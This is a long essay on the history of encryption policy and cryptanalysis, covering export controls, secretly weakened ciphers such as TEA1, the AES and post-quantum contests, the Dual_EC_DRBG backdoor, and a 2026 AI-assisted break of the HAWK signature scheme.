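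Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the rules were absurd. They restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into a cipher. The published code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence to export the program, or even the academic paper describing it. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995.

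In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's challenge to the export controls on encryption by two votes to one. The government argued that it was regulating what his program did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Under the rules, officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, could delay indefinitely once they had referred an application to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The rules were also hard to apply sensibly, since they generally exempted a printed book of encryption code but not the same text on a floppy disk.

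People often overstate the ruling by saying it settled that code is speech. The majority objected mainly to the licensing procedure and expressly left aside compiled programs. That omission matters for later proposals to restrict AI model weights. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

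Meanwhile Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole policy. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended that the government promote the widespread use of encryption. The detailed recommendations, which Gilmore (1996) circulated in *NRC Cryptography Report*, opposed any domestic ban on encryption and called for export controls to be gradually relaxed, though not abolished. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had received classified briefings, and the committee still concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without them. The committee also wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily because it considered DES good enough for most businesses, but EFF's machine broke DES two years later.

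From the end of 1996, the government first let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it largely gave up restricting exports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad without a licence, in most cases after a single review of the product. It also made a separate allowance for publicly available source code.

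### What the export rules left behind

Browsers and web servers choose a cipher by comparing lists of those they support. In the 1990s many servers included "export-grade" options so that foreign customers could connect. These used weak 512-bit public keys and short session keys. Operators had little reason to offer them after 2000, but removing an old option risks breaking somebody's connection, and many left them in place.

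In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that affected websites including the NSA's public site. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could alter a browser's opening message so that it appeared to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but a bug in software from Apple, Google, Microsoft and others caused the browser to accept it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours on about $100 worth of rented computers. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking one key could expose many connections.

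Logjam, announced that May, exploited the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key. This time the fault was in the protocol that browsers and servers followed, rather than a browser bug. After about a week of calculations for a particular 512-bit prime number, an attacker could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. The researchers found that 82 per cent of vulnerable servers shared a single prime, so one week of calculations was enough to attack about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

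Neither team reported finding a criminal who had used the flaw it discovered, and software makers share the blame for leaving obsolete options in place for fifteen years. But those options existed because of the export rules. Officials wrote the rules to weaken encryption for foreigners, but the rules also weakened it for Americans, long after the policy ended.

### Confusion about security or a conflict of aims

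Officials in the 1990s, like Inman before them, feared that adversaries would use good ciphers. They mostly did not misunderstand Kerckhoffs. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that exports would help foreign targets hide information from US intelligence, including military messages and terrorists' plans. The National Research Council likewise described the export dispute as a conflict between signals intelligence and the security needs of American business.

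Giving the police a way into encrypted communications creates an additional way in, and somebody has to guard the stored keys for as long as the system lasts. Officials confused the issue by denying that they had to choose between private communication and police access. The White House said there was a "false 'tension'" between the two, and that Clipper would balance them harmoniously. It presented the risk as an engineering problem that the NSA had already solved. The administration could have argued instead that catching criminals was worth the extra risk to everyone else, which would have been a respectable position that voters could have judged.

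It is hard to say how much the police lost when Clipper failed. Blaze pointed out in 2011 that investigators had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 reported wiretaps, and that it had not kept them from getting the evidence in any of the six. They could usually find the unencrypted text on somebody's computer. But the count leaves out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful, and it came before the makers of popular phones and messaging services began encrypting almost everything by default.

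The same dispute has continued with those products. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, according to press reports, and the next month Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. The European Commission scheduled a "technology roadmap" on lawful access to encrypted data for 2026. Police do face far more encryption than they did in 1993, but their critics also have a better example than Clipper of the risks of building in access for police. In 2024 US officials discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, and that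 December they advised people to use encrypted messaging.

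## Secret ciphers in mobile phones, transit cards and police radios

The NSA's secret cipher Skipjack withstood attack, but most secret ciphers were not designed by the NSA. Four of the best known are A5/1 in GSM mobile phones, GEA-1 in early mobile data, Crypto-1 in MIFARE Classic smart cards, and TEA1 in the TETRA radios that police forces and utilities use. All four turned out to be much weaker than their buyers had reason to believe.

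| Cipher | Introduced | Design public | Key length in bits | Key bits an attacker has to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1999 | 64 | 54 in early networks, fewer with shortcuts |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | 64 | 40 |
| Crypto-1 | 1994 | 2008 | 48 | far fewer than 48, because of flaws in the design |
| TEA1 | 1995 | 2023 | 80 | 32 |

All four are stream ciphers. They stretch the key into a long string of bits, called the keystream, and combine it with the message by XOR. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same keystream and recover the message.

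### Two phone ciphers

A5/1, the secret cipher for encrypting GSM calls, had a 64-bit key, but in early networks ten of those bits were always zero. The cipher's outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 researchers worked out the rest from an ordinary phone. A year later Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published a way to break A5/1 on a PC. After a long one-time calculation, one version of the attack needed only the keystream from two minutes of conversation and about a second of computing. Phones and base stations had the cipher built in, and most GSM networks were still using it ten years later.

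GEA-1 encrypted mobile data rather than calls. An expert group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets standards for phones and radios, designed it in 1998. The design stayed secret until an anonymous source gave it to academic researchers. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that the way the cipher loads its key leaves about 2⁴⁰ possibilities to test instead of 2⁶⁴, nearly 17 million times fewer. The attack requires 65 bits of known keystream and 44.5 gigabytes of memory.

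They concluded that the weakness was probably deliberate, because a flaw this severe was very unlikely to appear when they tried the same construction with randomly chosen components. The likely motive was export control, and 40 bits was also the American limit for mass-market exports. ETSI's stronger cipher, GEA-2, does not have this flaw, but they found a way to break it with less work than its 64-bit key should require.

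By 2021 few people depended on GEA-1 or GEA-2, though phones still contained both ciphers. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* that 2G networks still served some payment terminals, and phones that had lost a better signal. The researchers warned phone makers before publishing so that the manufacturers could remove GEA-1 with software updates. ETSI decided that future phones should not support GEA-2 either, according to *a backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, an announcement by CASA, the Bochum research group involved.

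### NXP against Radboud University

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that passengers in London and elsewhere used to pay for journeys and many employers used as a door pass. Its manufacturer, NXP, kept the card's cipher, Crypto-1, secret. Researchers worked out the design by examining the chip and studying how cards and readers communicated. In March 2008 a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that it could break the card's security. Its paper describes an attack that finds the key in less than a second, after one or two attempts to authenticate with a genuine reader.

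Even without those flaws, the 48-bit key was too short, as EFF's machine had shown ten years earlier. The researchers warned, in a statement quoted by djtechnocrat (2008), that the danger was greatest where every card and reader in a system shared one key, as might happen in an office building. A thief who recovered that key could make a pass for anyone.

NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the university from publishing. Its best argument was that some customers who already had the cards would need years to change their systems, a warning reported by the legal news service Out-Law. One of its directors said that NXP had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning, and regretted that the paper would appear before the company could take extra precautions (DutchNews, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008).

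On 18 July 2008, the judge refused to block publication. Radboud University (2008) summarised the ruling as saying that freedom of expression covers scientific papers and that a democratic society has a strong interest in seeing research published. A court could restrict that freedom only if there was an "urgent and obvious threat to society", according to the UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008). Silicon Semiconductor reported that the judge said any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", not from the article.

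This seems right about NXP, which had chosen the cipher and profited from it. It is a less satisfying answer to a transit operator or an office manager, who had not designed the chip or known it was weak. The maker may be at fault for a flaw, but publishing it still affects how soon thieves can use it. However, the researchers had told the Dutch government and NXP privately at once, and they held back the details from March until a conference in October. Waiting until every customer had replaced the cards would have taken years, during which other customers might have bought more of them. London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip around 2010, but replacing the old ones took much longer than the seven months the researchers had allowed.

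The ruling is also a limited precedent. The court decided an urgent request for an injunction without a full trial, and the case concerned a paper about a flawed product rather than a ready-made tool for cloning cards.

### How TEA1 loses 48 bits

ETSI standardised the TETRA radio system in 1995, and more than a hundred countries now use it. Most of the standard is public, but ETSI released the ciphers only to approved manufacturers who signed confidentiality agreements. The ciphers included TEA2 for European police and emergency services, and TEA3 for their counterparts elsewhere. TEA1 was for general use, including pipelines, railways and electricity grids, though some police forces and armies outside Europe also used it.

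Three Dutch researchers at the security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio by exploiting flaws in its software. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), reports that one of the ciphers, TEA1, accepts the advertised 80-bit key but shortens it before encrypting.

The key consists of ten bytes of eight bits each, but the register that drives the cipher holds only four. The cipher feeds in the key one byte at a time. As Crypto Museum's copy of the code shows, it mixes each byte with the oldest and newest bytes in the register and looks up the result in a table. The table's answer goes in at one end of the register and the oldest byte drops out at the other. After ten steps, all ten key bytes have influenced the result, but only four bytes remain. The number of keys to try has therefore fallen from

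$$2^{80}\approx 1.2\times10^{24}\quad\text{to}\quad 2^{32}=4{,}294{,}967{,}296,$$

which is a reduction by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{32}}=2^{48}\approx 2.8\times10^{14}.$$

Each short key corresponds to about 280 trillion 80-bit keys that all produce the same keystream, so an attacker does not need to know which of them the police chose. Meijer and his colleagues tried every short key in 52 seconds on a gaming graphics card. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

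The attacker also needs to recognise the right key. TETRA makes this easier because it sends some control messages several times, a fixed interval apart, to make sure they arrive, and encrypts each copy with a different keystream. If a guessed key decrypts all the copies to the same text, it is almost certainly correct. The attacker only has to listen, and he can use the method on old recordings. He can also combine the short keys from three radio channels to recover the full 80-bit key, which took the researchers seven minutes.

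ETSI denied that this was a back door. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that his organisation would have preferred a strong key but could not have exported TEA1 with one (Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). The committee that ran the TETRA project did not learn of the shortened key until the designers delivered the cipher. Manufacturers knew, but a customer who had not signed the confidentiality agreement had no way to check. The weakness was deliberate and hidden, so "back door" seems a fair description, even if the motive was to get an export licence.

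Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is hard to accept. The idle computers that broke a 40-bit Netscape message in 1995 took eight days. Breaking a 32-bit key takes 1/256 of the work, so they would have needed about 45 minutes if they could test TEA1 keys as quickly. Crypto Museum reports that the researchers later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998 to make the same point.

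The team found no serious weakness in another TETRA cipher, TEA2, although it had been just as secret. TEA3 has a table in which two different inputs give the same output, which looks like a mistake. The British government's cryptographers told Murgatroyd that it did not matter. Their government might want to listen in, so this was limited reassurance, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, told Zetter that he could not see a way to exploit the table either.

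### Repairs and publication

Midnight Blue reported its findings to the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until the summer of 2023 to publish them. Software updates could fix some of the flaws, but not the one in TEA1, because a radio with a repaired cipher could no longer communicate with the others. To switch ciphers, an operator has to update or replace every radio in the network, and until 2023 many TEA1 customers were not allowed to have TEA2. Operators also keep these networks for a long time. Denmark has extended its emergency-service contract to 2034, with an option to 2039, according to Telecompaper's *Motorola Solutions extends Denmark TETRA network contract*.

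ETSI had already designed replacements and at first planned to keep them secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI was following the "strong recommendations of governments", made on national-security grounds. When she said that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity, he replied that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". He added that ETSI could publish the ciphers if it wished and that he did not know why it didn't.

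Three months later, in October 2023, the ETSI committee agreed unanimously to release all seven TETRA ciphers, old and new, with the methods for authentication and key management. *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* (Zetter) recounts that critics of the secrecy had included customers and some of ETSI's own members. ETSI (2023) now argued that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The release came more than 25 years too late to do that for the four original ciphers, but it did let researchers outside ETSI's circle study them. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a study of TEA3, relies on the published details.

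In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported more TETRA vulnerabilities. Some users with especially sensitive traffic, such as special forces, add a second layer of encryption that runs from one radio to the other. Murgatroyd had recommended this in 2023, and Meijer and his colleagues had suggested it as a likely remedy while warning that they could not vouch for it. Meijer's team then extracted a popular version of this encryption from a radio made by Sepura. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that one variant uses AES, a respected public cipher, with a 128-bit key that the software cuts to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. Using a public cipher had not protected anyone, because the code that prepared its keys was secret.

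According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, export rules were apparently the reason again, and customers were again not clearly told. Murgatroyd, who was no longer chair by then, answered that this layer was never part of ETSI's standard and that suppliers and customers agreed on the key length. That is a reasonable defence of ETSI, but a weaker one of the suppliers, because their customers had not been clearly told what they were choosing.

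Networks that had tried to move away from TEA1 gradually, by running it alongside a stronger cipher, were also vulnerable. Both ciphers used the same network key, so an attacker could recover the key through TEA1 and use it to read the traffic that the stronger cipher protected. The only remedy was to turn TEA1 off completely and then change every key.

The team also showed that one of ETSI's repairs did not work. A TETRA radio's keystream depends on its key and the time, and the radio takes the time from broadcasts that anyone can forge. An attacker can set the radio's clock back to make it reuse an old keystream, then use what he knows or guesses about a new message to read an old message encrypted with the same keystream. ETSI had changed the standard to prevent this, but the team could still recover keystreams from updated radios.

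Attackers do not always need to break a cipher. In October 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a student accused of stopping four high-speed trains with a false alarm on the railway's TETRA system (Focus Taiwan, *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*, 2026). According to the indictment, as described in 張's *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (2026), a friend gave him the network's settings and he guessed a radio's identity number. These are identifiers rather than keys, so publishing or hiding the TEA1 cipher would have made no difference to an attack of this kind.

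### Selection bias in the record

These cases don't show that secret ciphers are generally weak, since the ciphers became known because they broke. If companies used a hundred secret ciphers and only ten were weak, those ten would still supply most of the papers and nearly all the headlines, because researchers who extract a sound cipher have little to publish. Public ciphers are sometimes broken too, as FEAL was.

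Intelligence agencies still protect some of their own messages with secret ciphers, and nobody has publicly broken the ones in current use. Unlike a card company, these agencies can test a design for years and try to recover any machine that goes missing. They also issue relatively few machines, and only to people they have vetted.

The record also makes secret ciphers look safer than they are, because someone who breaks one may prefer to keep quiet. When Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA, Zetter pointed out that an intelligence agency would be unlikely to tell him about one. The researchers learned that a team in Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. For decades, the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines whose secret ciphers appeared to them to be unbroken, while the CIA and West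 German intelligence secretly owned the firm and could read much of what its customers sent.

Some of these ciphers were weakened deliberately, which further complicates the comparison. TEA1 and TEA2 came from the same standard in the same period and were equally secret, but TEA1 had to satisfy export officials, while TEA2 was for European police. TEA1 was weaker because of export policy, not secrecy. GEA-2 and Crypto-1 are better evidence for the usual view that secrecy makes ciphers weaker, though they are only two examples, because nobody has shown that their designers weakened them on purpose.

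The cases do support a narrower claim, made by Meijer and his colleagues, that trying to keep a cipher secret while distributing it in millions of devices is a strategy that "eventually collapses". ETSI required licences even from firms that repaired or destroyed TEA2 radios, yet the researchers found software containing the cipher on the internet. They add that losing secrecy need not be fatal if the cipher is secure without it, which is Kerckhoffs's principle. TEA2 seems to have met that test.

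Secrecy also hid the deliberate weakening from the people it harmed. Netscape's foreign customers could find out that they had 40-bit keys, and critics of DES could argue about its 56-bit key before the government adopted the cipher. A railway that bought TEA1 believed it had an 80-bit key. Its managers did not know that the effective key length was only 32 bits, so they could not decide whether that was good enough for their signals.

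Publishing the ciphers would not necessarily have exposed every flaw sooner. The flaw that let attackers turn back a radio's clock was visible in ETSI's public documents for more than two decades before anyone reported it. Meijer and his colleagues say that anyone could have found it without seeing the secret ciphers. They suspect that the secrecy of the rest of the system discouraged people from looking. The equipment was also expensive and hard to get.

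## Ciphers and standards chosen in public: AES, Dual_EC_DRBG and the post-quantum contest

When EFF's machine broke DES in July 1998, the US government had already been looking for a replacement for more than a year. It ran this search quite differently from how it had handled DES or Clipper. NIST invited designs from anywhere in the world, published them with the designers' own analysis, and encouraged everyone to try to break them. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind. But a few years later NIST published a random-number generator that very probably contained a back door, and kept it in its standard for nearly eight years after outsiders publicly explained the problem.

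### The contest for DES's successor

NIST announced its plan on 2 January 1997, took comments on the rules, and issued the formal call in September. It wanted a cipher that encrypted 128 bits at a time, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Entrants had to supply a full specification, working code and their own analysis of known attacks, and agree to charge no royalties (Roback and Dworkin 1999, *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference*). Twenty-one entries arrived by the June 1998 deadline. NIST rejected six as incomplete and presented the other fifteen at a conference in Ventura, California, that August. It told the audience that it had not tested whether any of them were secure.

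The export rules still applied. NIST gave out two free CDs, one with the specifications and one with the code. Foreign entrants could take the specifications home, but nobody could take the code out of the United States or Canada without a licence.

Much of the early criticism came from rival entrants. Vincent Rijmen, a co-designer of the Belgian entry Rijndael, and Lars Knudsen, who had worked on two other entries, published weaknesses in the Australian entry LOKI97 in a note dated the day of the deadline. Three designers of Twofish attacked the Costa Rican entry FROG three days before the conference. FROG's key determined the sequence of operations, and its presenter argued that this hid the process from an attacker.

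Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was broken on the day it was presented. It was the only cipher attendees had not been able to see beforehand. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) dates the attack to that day, 20 August, and thanks the presenter for patiently answering questions. He had said that there were no practical differential or linear attacks, but the attack that broke Magenta was of neither type.

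Magenta splits a 128-bit key into two halves. It uses the first half in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the second half only in rounds 3 and 4. An attacker who guesses the first half can undo the outer rounds and see what the middle two did. To test his guess, he chooses two messages that will feed identical data into the scrambling step of round 3 if the guess is right. That step must then give the same result for both messages, whatever the second half of the key is. With a wrong guess, the results will almost certainly differ. He can therefore find the first half in about 2⁶⁴ trials and look for the second half separately, much as Hobbs picked locks one lever at a time, instead of trying all 2¹²⁸ combinations.

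The attack needed 2⁶⁴ chosen messages, so it was impractical. But a cipher with 128-bit keys should not have a weakness of that size, and NIST had fourteen others to choose from. The contest also gave skilled people a motive to look for weaknesses, because a researcher who broke a rival's cipher gained a publication and improved his own entry's chances. The reviewers of Skipjack had only a few days and could not publish their evidence.

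### Why Rijndael won

In August 1999 NIST narrowed the candidates to five finalists. Nobody had broken any of them, so analysts attacked versions with fewer rounds to estimate each one's safety margin. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) gives the results known when NIST made its choice.

| Finalist | Submitted by | Rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
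|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 11 of 16 core rounds, without the outer layers | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 15 of 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 7 of 10, 7 of 12 or 9 of 14, depending on key length | Adequate |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 9 of 32 | High |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five colleagues | 6 of 16 | High |

By these figures, Rijndael was among the less cautious choices. NIST was wary of the comparison, partly because a simple cipher attracts more analysts and so looks weaker than a complex one that fewer people study. It also admitted that judging the strength of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". Several people asked NIST to add rounds to Rijndael. It declined because they disagreed about how many to add, and because the change would have put much of the performance testing in doubt.

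NIST thought all five were secure enough, so it chose between them on other qualities. Rijndael ran well on everything from large processors to smart cards, needed little memory and switched keys quickly. It was also relatively easy to protect against attackers who measure a chip's power use while it encrypts. In one test on a smart-card processor, the protected version of Rijndael took 13,867 clock cycles, while Twofish, the next fastest, took 36,694 and MARS took 73,327. These criteria were sensible because people tend to switch off security that slows their equipment.

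Rijndael also avoided the suspicion that surrounded DES's tables. It has a single table, which its designers built from a published formula. They said that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the table. Some critics then complained that the formula was too tidy and might help an attacker. The worry was reasonable, but outsiders could investigate it themselves, and it has not led to a break.

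NIST announced its choice in October 2000 and published the standard in November 2001. In June 2003 CNSS, the committee that sets policy for classified American systems, approved AES for information up to SECRET, and up to TOP SECRET with 192- or 256-bit keys. CNSS's *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2003) says that the decision followed a review by the NSA. The government was now willing to protect its own secrets with a cipher designed by two Belgians, even though any foreign power could read the design. It also kept its secret ciphers, and the policy encouraged agencies to use a mixture. The NSA still had to certify each product, since careless programming can make a good cipher insecure. Guidance from NSA (2021) still approved AES with 256-bit keys up to TOP SECRET.

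The best public attack on the full cipher is less than four times faster than trying every key. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to find a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 steps instead of 2^128. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich had found a much larger shortcut for 256-bit keys, but it works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys related in a way the attacker has chosen, which properly built systems do not do.

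### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door

Ciphers need keys that nobody can predict. Computers usually make these keys by starting from a small amount of true randomness and stretching it with a generator. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. Three used familiar ciphers and hash functions. The fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, and Schneier estimated that it was about a thousand times slower than the others.

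Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. Adding $s$ copies of a point $P$ together gives a point written $sP$. A computer can do this quickly even when $s$ is hundreds of bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $s$ from $P$ and $sP$.

The standard printed two points, $P$ and $Q$. The generator keeps a secret number $s$, its state. At each step it uses $P$ to update the state and $Q$ to produce output:

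$$s_{1}=x(s_{0}P),\qquad \text{output}_1=x(s_{1}Q)\ \text{without its first 16 bits},$$

where $x(\cdot)$ means the horizontal coordinate of a point. The next state will be $s_2=x(s_1P)$. An outsider who sees the output knows most of the point $s_1Q$, but he needs $s_1P$, and ordinarily he cannot get from one to the other.

But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. He can multiply the point behind the output by $d$:

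$$d\,(s_1Q)=s_1(dQ)=s_1P.$$

The horizontal coordinate of the result is the generator's next state, which lets him calculate all its later output. The 16 missing bits hardly slow him down, because they have only 65,536 possible values. About half of these give no point on the curve, and he can test the rest against the next few bytes of output.

Someone could easily know $d$, because the simplest way to make $Q$ is to multiply $P$ by a secret number, which also reveals $d$. When two computers set up an encrypted connection, they usually exchange some random numbers unencrypted and then use the same generator to make their secret keys. An eavesdropper who knows $d$ can work out the generator's state from those random numbers and predict the keys, without breaking into anything.

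Anyone who read the TEA1 cipher could exploit its weakness, but only the holder of $d$ could exploit Dual_EC_DRBG, even though the standard was completely public. In that sense its possible back door met Kerckhoffs's requirement, with $d$ as the key. Readers of the standard could see that a back door was possible, but not whether anyone had kept $d$. Its designers could have removed the doubt by deriving $Q$ from a public formula, as Rijndael's designers had done with their table.

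### Why the warnings took six years to work

Some people involved in writing the standard had noticed the problem. In 2005 two employees of Certicom, a company that specialised in elliptic curves, applied for a patent that described the trick as a way to let a trusted party recover keys. Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey, a co-designer of Twofish who by then worked at NIST, had asked in 2004 where $Q$ came from. He was told that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and did not want the matter discussed in public. As with DES, the reasons for the published numbers were kept secret.

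In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door in a short talk at a leading cryptography conference. They chose their own $Q$, so that they knew $d$, and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting anything. That November Schneier advised everyone to avoid the generator.

Very little happened. NIST pointed out that users could generate their own points, although a company that wanted government certification for the generator had to use the ones printed in the standard. Microsoft itself added Dual_EC_DRBG to Windows the following year, though not as the default.

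In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and had written the one containing Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In April 2014 NIST proposed removing the generator from the standard, and it completed the revision in 2015.

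Nobody has published $d$ or proved that the NSA has it, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for promoting such a slow generator with two unexplained points.

Because the standard was public, two people without security clearances were able to find the problem fourteen months after it came out, and careful programmers could avoid the generator from then on. But the critics had shown only that a back door was possible, and NIST had long relied on the NSA's expertise and had no procedure that required it to respond. Many cryptographers also assumed that nobody would choose such a slow generator when three better ones were available. They were partly right, because apparently nobody noticed until late 2013 that a bug stopped the version in OpenSSL, a widely used free library, from running at all. RSA's customers, however, were using the generator without having chosen it. As with the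 short DES key, the outsiders who found the flaw had no power to fix it.

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG, with a $Q$ it had supplied itself, in the NetScreen firewalls that companies and governments used to protect private connections. Juniper said this was safe because the firewall passed the output through a second generator. In December 2015 the company announced it had found unauthorised code in its software. Outside researchers took the software apart and found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another in 2012, and that the second generator never ran because of a programming error. Anyone who knew the number behind the new $Q$ could have read the traffic of customers who had installed the altered versions.

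The intruder took over an existing back door by changing a number in the generator. The public warning of 2007 may have shown the intruder how to do this, which is a real drawback of publishing. But the warning had also given Juniper five years to remove the generator, and it helped researchers work out within days what the altered number was for. NIST's decision to leave the generator in the standard seems to have done more harm than the warning.

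### The post-quantum contest

A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that now protect most internet connections. In December 2016 NIST called for replacements, again through an open contest. It accepted 69 entries in the first round, and researchers broke several of them within weeks. By 2020 it had narrowed the field to seven finalists and eight alternates. Researchers broke two of those fifteen in 2022.

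Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, was introduced in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, with a hidden structure that lets the owner solve them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM found a way to expose part of that structure by solving a much smaller set of equations. His paper, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, reported that recovering a key at the lowest proposed security level took 53 hours on average.

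SIKE, an alternate for exchanging keys, was broken more completely. In SIKE, two users each take a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and publish where that path sends certain points, so that both can arrive at the same secret. On 5 July NIST moved SIKE forward to a fourth round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the university in Leuven, showed how to use these published points and a theorem from 1997 to check guesses about the path one step at a time. Their program found a key at the lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single core of an old server processor.

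These late breaks support the process in one respect. NIST had not standardised either scheme, so governments and banks had nothing to replace. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some real connections in 2019, but combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. A secret evaluation might have missed the attacks too, and users would then have depended on the schemes before outsiders knew enough to object.

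But it is uncomfortable that Rainbow went unbroken for nearly seventeen years and came close to selection, and that the theorem used to break SIKE was a quarter of a century old. Daniel Bernstein, who had fought the export rules in court and had his own entries in the contest, calculated in 2023 that nearly half of the 69 original schemes were weaker than required. Some fell only slightly short. Even so, the contest is better evidence that NIST can discard weak designs before people rely on them than that the remaining designs are strong.

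NIST allowed for this uncertainty in its later choices. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA produces larger signatures but depends only on hash functions, so a breakthrough against lattices would not break it. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. It is also standardising Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme, and in 2022 it invited more signature schemes to add variety.

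### What AI found in 2026

HAWK, one of those additional signature schemes, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*, reached the third in May 2026. In July the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped it organise the work.

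HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in that lattice would make an attack on the scheme possible, but they had not established whether an attacker could do so. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that two copies of the model worked on the idea together, and that one dismissed it too early but the other made it work. The estimated number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The attack recovered a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

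The attack still cannot practically break the versions of HAWK intended for real use. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) puts the security of HAWK-512 at 108 bits at most, against a target of 128, and says it could conceivably be as low as 81. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) therefore says NIST is now very unlikely to adopt it. It also notes that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. The same was largely true of the attack on SIKE, which suggests that public review often fails because too few people have the time to try everything.

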